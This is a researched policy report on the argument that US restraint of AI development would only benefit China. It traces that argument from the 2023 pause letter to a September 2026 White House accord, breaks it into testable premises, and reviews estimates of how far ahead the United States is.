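# The argument that AI restraint would only hand advantage to China

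## What the argument says and who has made it

Since 2023, American politicians, officials and company heads have repeatedly argued against limits on artificial intelligence by saying that China would not accept the same limits, so the United States would slow down alone and lose its lead. They have made this argument against a six-month pause in training, state safety laws and government testing of new models. In September 2026, President Donald Trump used it to oppose a slowdown that the heads of several of the largest AI companies had asked for. In this report, "restraint" means any deliberate limit on AI development or release, from required testing to a full pause.

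In its strongest short form, the argument is that the United States leads China in AI by only months, and that whoever leads will have an advantage in war, intelligence and industry and will set the terms on which other countries use the technology. On this view, American rules bind only American companies, so if the rules slow those companies down, Chinese developers will catch up or overtake them. The dangerous systems that lawmakers hoped to prevent will still arrive a little later, from companies that answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and the United States will have lost some or all of its lead without becoming safer.

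The word "only" belongs to that last step. A person can accept that a safety rule gives up part of the lead and still support it, if it does enough good in return. Saying that restraint would *only* help China means that it does no good, or none that lasts once China has caught up. This is a much stronger claim than saying that restraint would give up some of the lead, and speakers in the debate rarely say which they mean.

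### Models, chips and kinds of restraint

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023. By June 2026 the term applied to Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at cyberattack and defence worried the White House. Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to their models. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

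Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, and a large training run uses many thousands of them for weeks or months. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments focus most on compute because chips are physical objects they can control. Few companies can make the best chips, and customs officers can stop them at a border, which isn't possible with a published algorithm.

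American export controls are based on that fact. In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. People who use the China argument against domestic rules often support these controls. The two positions are consistent, because the US can widen its lead either by speeding up or by slowing China down, and export controls are meant to slow China down.

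Proposals for restraint at home differ a great deal in how much they would slow anyone:

- A pause stops the training of models above some level, for a fixed time or until some condition holds.
- Licences and compute limits make a developer get permission before training above a certain size, or cap the size outright.
- Disclosure and reporting duties make companies tell the government or the public what they are training, how they test it and what has gone wrong.
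- Testing rules give a government or an outside body some time with a model before the public gets it.
- Audits check whether a company follows its own safety procedures.
- Pacing slows the rate at which capabilities grow without halting development. One version is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a company may not use a new model to help build stronger ones.

A country or company can adopt any of these either unilaterally or as part of a deal in which rivals promise to do the same. The China argument is strongest against unilateral restraint.

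### 2023: replies to the pause letter

The argument predates the current debate. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that breaking up Facebook would strengthen its Chinese competitors, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". The argument became a standard reply in AI policy within days of an open letter in late March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, organised the letter, and Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed it. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, they asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments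 to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one. The signatories objected to an "out-of-control race" between labs, while their critics saw a race between countries.

An official reply came on March 30, when General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, warned a congressional subcommittee about the negative effects of a pause, as MeriTalk reported. A week later, Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Fortune (2023) reported. But he also called for getting everyone together as soon as possible to discuss guardrails.

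The fullest early statement of the argument is in the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), held on April 19. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that a pause was a greater risk than the one the letter's signatories feared, because "near-peer competitors" would leap ahead. He then asked three witnesses whether other countries could be expected to pause, and what would happen if the United States paused alone.

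Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, spoke mostly about enforcement and said that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible". He also doubted that the United States would know how to use the time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage that America had ceded. He also worried that Chinese models would become the world's standard, because Beijing had said that generative models must display socialist characteristics. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity firm Shift5, said that adversaries would carry on and that America would give up its leadership on ethics and norms as well as its military edge.

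Nobody in this exchange put a figure on the American lead or estimated how much of it six months would use up. Sankar and Lospinoso also had a commercial interest, since both led companies with military customers, and Sankar had just urged the Pentagon to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on capabilities that would frighten adversaries. All three witnesses nevertheless wanted regulation. Matheny asked for a licensing regime covering the compute that goes into large models, compulsory reports on large training runs, and limits on sharing powerful models freely. Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach, and Lospinoso said there was "unfortunately" a need for regulation.

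Matheny even gave a reason for a pause. He thought a new AI-built cyberweapon or bioweapon would most likely come from models that someone had stolen from the United States or built with American chips. He called the labs' weak security "the strongest argument for a pause", since they needed to fix it before adversaries took what they were building. If he was right, developing AI quickly without securing it also helps China, and a flat objection to slowing down doesn't account for that.

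Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a similar double position the following month. On May 16 he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus, at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He told the senators that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, Associated Press, 2023). But he also warned that regulators might "slow down American industry" in such a way that China or somebody else made faster progress. In 2023, people who made the argument were mostly opposing one blunt measure, and they usually had others they would accept.

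### 2024 and 2025: from a pause to state laws

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. The bill would not have stopped anyone from training larger models, but OpenAI still opposed it, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. The company also said that the federal government should make rules affecting American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, though his main objection was that it singled out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53,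 a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

By then the argument had reached the White House. Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both passages, along with a submission in which OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race, and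 calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". The name is loaded, but it reflects a change since 2023, when the witnesses had said that a pause would sacrifice too much. By 2025 politicians were saying something close to that about regulation in general.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the general version of the argument to four technology executives on May 8, 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that the United States had come to "a fork in the road". The choice was between entrepreneurial freedom and, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, "the command and control policies of Europe". Cruz thus presented China as the threat but used Europe as his example of bad policy. He left Chinese regulation out of the choice, though it might have complicated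 the picture.

Altman was one of the four. Cruz asked him how close China was, and he said it was hard to tell but that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025). He still wanted "sensible regulation", but now on the condition that it "does not slow us down", which, read literally, rules out any safety measure that takes time. Two years earlier he had treated slower American progress as one risk to weigh against others.

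Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri writes that the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The moratorium would have covered state disclosure rules as well as anything stricter. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Cruz, who had championed a version of it, voted with the majority. The vote suggests a limit to the argument's influence, because senators of both parties accepted the premise about competition with China and still would not stop the states from legislating. The White House kept to its course and published its AI Action Plan later that month. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* summarizes the plan as treating winning the race as a national security and economic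 imperative.

### 2026: a testing order and a call to slow down

In May 2026 Trump used the argument to explain why he had cancelled the signing of an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of models such as Mythos, hours before the ceremony. The order included a programme for government testing before release. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". About two weeks later, on June 2, he signed a scaled-back version. Under it, companies may volunteer to let the government test powerful new models for thirty days before public release, down from ninety in the earlier draft.

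Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, tells this story and notes that China has binding rules requiring companies to vet their training data and test models before release. These rules are far more burdensome than anything in either draft of the order. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, does not recommend copying them, but they matter for judging the May cancellation because Trump was treating a testing window as a handicap for the American side alone.

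The same administration acted much more forcefully later in June, when it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. This was unilateral restraint on an American company's best models. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that the administration had to use export control law because the United States had no law specific to AI safety.

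The sharpest turn came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled agreement. This was consistent with the letter Musk had signed in 2023, but it was a large change from Altman's position at the Cruz hearing sixteen months before. None of them offered to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and he asked for common standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with authoritarian powers, including China. The company heads were still concerned about rivals who do not follow, but they now made those rivals' participation a condition of slowing down.

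Trump answered the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. He said that there could be guardrails, but that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and within two days he was speaking of a "hoax" and, in the headline of CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), a "sick conspiracy". He made the hoax remark in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a milder line and wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", as long as the country kept its edge over China.

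David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, attacked the companies' motives. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would use rules to hold back newer ones, and he suspected that the companies feared lawsuits over cyberattacks. But he also told them that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to slow down, and that they didn't need anyone's permission. That is hard to reconcile with the China argument, because if a slower Anthropic or OpenAI hands the lead to Beijing, it does so whether the company slows by choice or by law. Sacks's real objection seems to be to government control, which is a separate issue from competition with China.

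In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) argues that there are two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or own the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. By Leavy's account, China is already ahead in open-weight models. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and developing countries are adopting Chinese systems quickly. Leavy fears that inspections, tests before release and a power to recall models would put an end to American open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that anyone may copy. The lead in open-weight models is a lead in use, whereas Trump was talking about a lead in capability. A country can be ahead in one and behind in the other, and slower training would not necessarily affect the lead in use.

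The quarrel led to a document that both sides could sign. On September 29 Trump, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI put their names to the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

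1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
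4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from all of the above and sees that the company acts on what they report.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the executives for "self-policing", while the text leaves open that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee the arrangement and used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres.

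None of the four layers sets a speed limit or a waiting period. Fixing a fault that an auditor finds may take time, but no company has promised to train more slowly. That probably explains how the president could sign two weeks after rejecting a slowdown. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Trump rejected the company heads' other request, to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In April 2023 Matheny had dismissed a joint pause because he thought nobody could verify one. Trump's reason was the US lead in AI, so he might reject an agreement even if inspectors could verify it.

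## Breaking the argument into claims that can be tested

When Senator Rounds opposed a pause in 2023 and Trump opposed a slowdown in 2026, both relied on several separate claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Against any particular measure, the argument has five premises:

1. The measure slows American progress.
2. The delay is large relative to the lead. Losing a month matters little if the lead is two years and a great deal if it is six weeks.
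3. China does not slow as a result. This fails if Chinese developers depend on American work and have to wait for it.
4. China would not reciprocate, meaning that it would not choose to slow down, either under an agreement or because it shared the worry.
5. A smaller or lost lead is worse than the risk the measure reduces.

Only the last premise involves a judgement about values. The others are predictions, and evidence can count for or against them.

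Earlier writers divided the argument into fewer claims. Navigating AI Risks' 2023 newsletter essay *Regulate or Compete?* has two questions: whether regulation holds back innovation, and whether the American lead is large enough to absorb the loss. Abiri finds three assumptions: that a burst of fast, deregulated development produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away. Neither list includes China's response as a separate item, although opponents of a pause have relied heavily on it.

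They also tend to conflate China choosing to slow down with China being slowed by an American delay. In Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, the journalist Robert Wright quotes a Microsoft executive who did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down just because Americans had decided to. Even if that prediction is right, an American delay could still hold Chinese developers back, because followers have less to copy when the best models improve more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open-source models close the gap to the best ones within months.

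How much an American delay would hold back Chinese labs depends on how they keep up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic thinks they stay close because they get American compute, through smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and because they systematically copy American models. A delay would hold back a lab that copies American models, since it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, but a lab that trains its own models on smuggled chips could carry on.

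The fifth premise depends on how much a lead matters. Some advocates of racing expect the first country with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could dominate every rival. In that case, arriving a month late might be as bad as arriving years late. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is sceptical of such an advantage because Chinese labs could probably follow closely, and because the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

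Even if winning the AI race would be very valuable, restraint might not hand China an advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might motivate a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Wright argues that if AI threw American society into chaos while China stayed stable, America would also have lost to China. A rule that prevented the chaos would then help the United States compete, even if it slowed American developers.

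### "Any restraint" and "this much restraint"

The claim that any restraint helps China requires only that a measure cause some American delay that China does not match. Most measures that one country adopts alone probably do that, if only because engineers spend time on safety reports instead of training models. But the delay might be a day, which is too short to justify rejecting a useful rule.

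Much more has to be true for a particular measure to end America's lead, yet people often claim that one would with as little evidence. In 2024 the website stopsb1047.com warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. For the warning to be true, a bill about safety plans, audits and shutdown controls would have had to erase the entire American lead.

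| What a speaker says | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Any restraint helps China. | The measure delays American developers, and China slows by less. |
| This measure would cost America its lead. | The American delay, minus any slowing in China, is longer than the whole lead. |
| This measure is not worth it. | The lost part of the lead does more harm than the measure prevents. |
| This measure would only help China. | The measure prevents no lasting harm. |
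| A joint slowdown would fail too. | China would refuse it, or would cheat without getting caught. |

Amodei supports safety laws even though he accepts the objection that China would "just jump ahead" if American laws slowed American companies. He called that objection "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that his September 2026 essay says democracies should slow down only as far as lets American companies keep their lead over China. He also wants strict verification of any agreement, because the United States could lose out badly if it held back in the belief that China would do the same and China didn't.

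### Compute, models and applications

All of these claims refer to a lead, but countries can lead in different things. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a useful partial answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which divides the contest into three:

- Compute is where America is far ahead. Alexander, writing in 2025, put the American advantage at about ten to one, which he thought was worth one to two years. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.
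- Models depend mostly on the compute that trains them, so the American advantage carries over. New methods don't add much to it, because they spread quickly from one country to the other, or somebody steals them.
- Applications are what people do with the models, in factories, schools, drones and weapons. Alexander thinks China is most likely to win here, because it already outdoes America at most advanced manufacturing and can override worries about jobs or copyright.

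He says China has built its strategy around this. It expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accepts weaker models in the meantime, and tries to put them to work sooner than America does. China's official AI plan, called AI+, fits that description. Transformer notes that it concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence.

A rule may affect only one of the three. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the handful of companies that train the largest models. Alexander estimates that such laws, together with the audits that campaigners might ask for next, would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a training run, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulates applications instead. As passed, it required schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess the effects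 every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks a law like that could do more damage, because it discourages small organisations from using AI at all, and having more chips than China doesn't make up for that.

Evidence about one contest can mislead in another. If Chinese factories adopt robots faster than American ones, that is a reason to examine the Colorado law closely, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI can spare a month for testing.

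Alexander's arithmetic suits some rules better than others, though. It expresses a rule's cost as a share of the training budget, and a rich company can cover a 1 percent cost by buying more chips. More chips wouldn't shorten a sixty-day waiting period. The boundaries may also weaken as models improve. Alexander says that China's robots and drones would look much less impressive if American models became superintelligent first.

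### A simple formula

For measures that cost time, a short piece of bookkeeping helps. It is only an aid to thinking and not a published result:

new lead = L − (1 − k)d + r

L is the American lead, in months, on a given capability. The restraint measure delays American developers by d months in reaching that capability. The pass-through, k, is the share of this delay that also delays China because China learns from or copies American work. It usually lies between 0 and 1. Any further slowing that China chooses is r, also in months. Chinese developers are therefore delayed by kd + r months, and the new American lead is L + kd + r − d.

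Suppose the lead is eight months, a testing rule causes a three-month delay, and half of that delay passes through to China. Suppose also that China does not choose to slow down. These numbers are picked for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. The new lead is 8 − (0.5 × 3) = 6.5 months. With no pass-through it would be five months, and with full pass-through it would stay at eight. If half the delay passed through and China also chose to slow by one month, the lead would be 7.5 months.

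The lead disappears when d reaches (L + r) / (1 − k). In the example without reciprocity, that is sixteen months, so an eighteen-month pause would leave China a month ahead, while the three-month rule would shorten the lead by less than a fifth. If nothing passes through, the lead disappears after eight months. Anyone who says that the three-month rule would give China the lead, and who accepts a pass-through of one half, must believe that the lead is less than about six weeks.

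The formula treats every month as equal, but a month matters more if progress speeds up. A six-month lead means twice the capability if capability doubles every six months, and eight times if it doubles every two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If he is right, a month's delay gives up more capability now than it did in 2023. A leader whose models do much of the research might also keep pulling further ahead, in which case a delay of d reduces its lead by more than d. However, more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so a country with nine times the compute, which is Parrack's figure, may be able to recover a lead that it has partly lost.

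The four quantities also affect one another. A measure that improves security can preserve the lead by making theft harder. Alexander's example is SB 53, which makes large developers report how they protect their unreleased model weights. He concludes that it is too early to know even whether safety rules slow America down relative to China or speed it up. Better security would also lower the pass-through, so later American delays would reduce the lead by more.

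China's choice may depend on what comes with the restraint. Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. r could even be negative if Beijing saw an American pause as an opportunity and sped up.

The formula also doesn't include the fifth premise. It gives the size of the remaining lead, but someone still has to decide whether the safety gained was worth the months lost.

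### The critique of race rhetoric

People who make this argument rarely supply these numbers, and some critics think that is because its real use is to avoid rules. Abiri writes that officials and companies have tied AI leadership so closely to national survival that leniency looks like the only patriotic option, and the debate shifts from how much to regulate to whether to regulate at all. He cites the companies' 2025 advice to the Trump administration, in which OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

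Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued this point longest. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. He has since called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost exclusively in the West, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He says that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from investments or looser rules, and that the real race to human-level AI is between companies based mainly in the United States.

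Much of the detail comes from a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI mentions China more than thirty times and gives the need to beat it as a reason for building data centres faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright rules. According to the article, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

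Some opponents of safety rules also favour selling advanced chips to China, which Alexander finds hard to reconcile with a fear of losing to China. He cites a calculation that such sales could cut America's advantage in compute to about two to one, a far greater loss than any safety law under discussion would cause. David Sacks, whom Alexander criticises, defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, and selling chips helps by that measure. His position is coherent, but someone who defines winning by whose products the world uses has less reason to fear a few months' delay in training the next model.

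A speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false, however. A company that would profit from weak rules may be right that strict ones would slow it down, and it probably knows more about the delay than its critics do. Critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks. The article also grants that some people who talk of a race are sincere. Amodei, who asks for binding rules on his own company, accepts much of the argument, though he too sells frontier models, and tighter chip controls would hold back his Chinese competitors.

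Calling the race a fiction also ignores some of Abiri's own evidence. He reports that Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI. They kept security assessments and strict content controls, but Abiri reads the change as an effort to avoid slowing development. American officials give much the same reason for loosening their own rules.

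## How far ahead the United States is

Analysts cannot observe the lead in the formula directly, so they estimate it by giving American and Chinese models the same tests. They take the best Chinese score and count the months between the first American model to reach it and the Chinese model that did. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, and it is less certain because it is a forecast. Most published figures are backward-looking.

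### Months behind on common tests

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so analysts can compare models scored on different tests. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

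DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score on March 31, so DeepSeek was eight months behind. Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model when V3.2 came out, scored 154.0, 9.4 points more. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate 9.4 points is also eight months of progress.

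The average lag has been shorter in 2026. Since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, according to Epoch AI. The strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so this is a rough comparison of China with the United States. The average gap was 8 points, which would have taken nearly seven months to cover at the old rate. If American developers covered it in four, they were improving faster than before, and a lag of fewer months may still be a large difference in ability.

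The American lead looked much smaller after Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the United States was six to 12 months ahead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

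scaling01 measured K3's lag in two ways. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. Epoch's index also includes very hard mathematics, and there K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The forward-looking gap was longer still. If Chinese progress stayed on trend, a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners.

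Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent as of March, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. So in early 2026 the gap was either under 3 percent or about 15 percent, depending on the tests used. Converting either figure into months would require knowing how fast scores on those tests were rising. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as putting the gap at two to three months.

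By late November the headlines had reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. The article blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also tests Chinese models, because Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was level overall with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

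The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though.

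These results are hard to reconcile with a lead of six weeks, at least in cyberattack, though they don't measure the lag in months. An earlier UK AISI analysis put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. That suggests the lead has shrunk but still exists.

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train for a test, especially a public one, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest how much this might affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 percent on three public sets of competition mathematics for school students, about the same as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 42 percent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

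Training for the test is only one possible explanation. The mathematics problems have also become too easy to separate good models from better ones, and the private test covers a single kind of work. Outsiders can't check the private test, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants its own companies to win. Still, a developer can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen, which makes private tests better evidence than a company's own choice of benchmarks. Moonshot, for example, published 35 benchmarks for K3, and none covered cyber, biology or chemistry.

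A second problem is that outsiders mostly test models that companies have released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. On June 9, the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at almost the same level. A comparison of public models in May would have missed three months of American progress. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), gave this as a reason to think the gap "may in fact be widening".

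If an American company finishes a model and then spends three months testing it, public rankings show China catching up, even though the company already has the model and can use it for research. Delaying a release immediately reduces the lead in products, but it reduces the lead in capability only if it also slows work on the next model. Public rankings may understate the American lead by less than the full delay, because Chinese companies can hold models back too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

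For released models, the evidence best supports a lead of about four to eight months in late 2026. Estimates of one to three months rest on a coding-heavy index or on one professor's judgement. Unreleased American models probably widen the lead, but how much depends on what Chinese companies are also keeping back. Even an exact figure would describe only the current lead. On December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that the better question for pacing is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and copied models.

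### Converting compute into months

China's own chips are its weakest point. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours export controls, estimated that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputer capacity. Parrack and Alexander give higher estimates, of nine and ten to one. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

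A ratio like this says nothing about time until someone assumes how fast developers increase their compute. Alexander's figure in Astral Codex Ten, one to two years for a tenfold advantage, implies that the leader's compute grows between roughly threefold and tenfold a year. On this assumption:

lead in months = (12 to 24) × log₁₀(compute ratio)

The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so a fivefold advantage is worth about 8 to 17 months. Epoch measured an average US lead of seven months through the end of 2025, which is below the low end of that range.

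The difference probably has several causes. The ratio compares countries, but a single company trains each model, and a country's chips also serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese developers can also learn from American methods without repeating every experiment that led to them. New chips take time to affect models, since companies have to install them and then finish a training run. The formula is best for comparing chip policies, and the test results are a better guide to the present lead.

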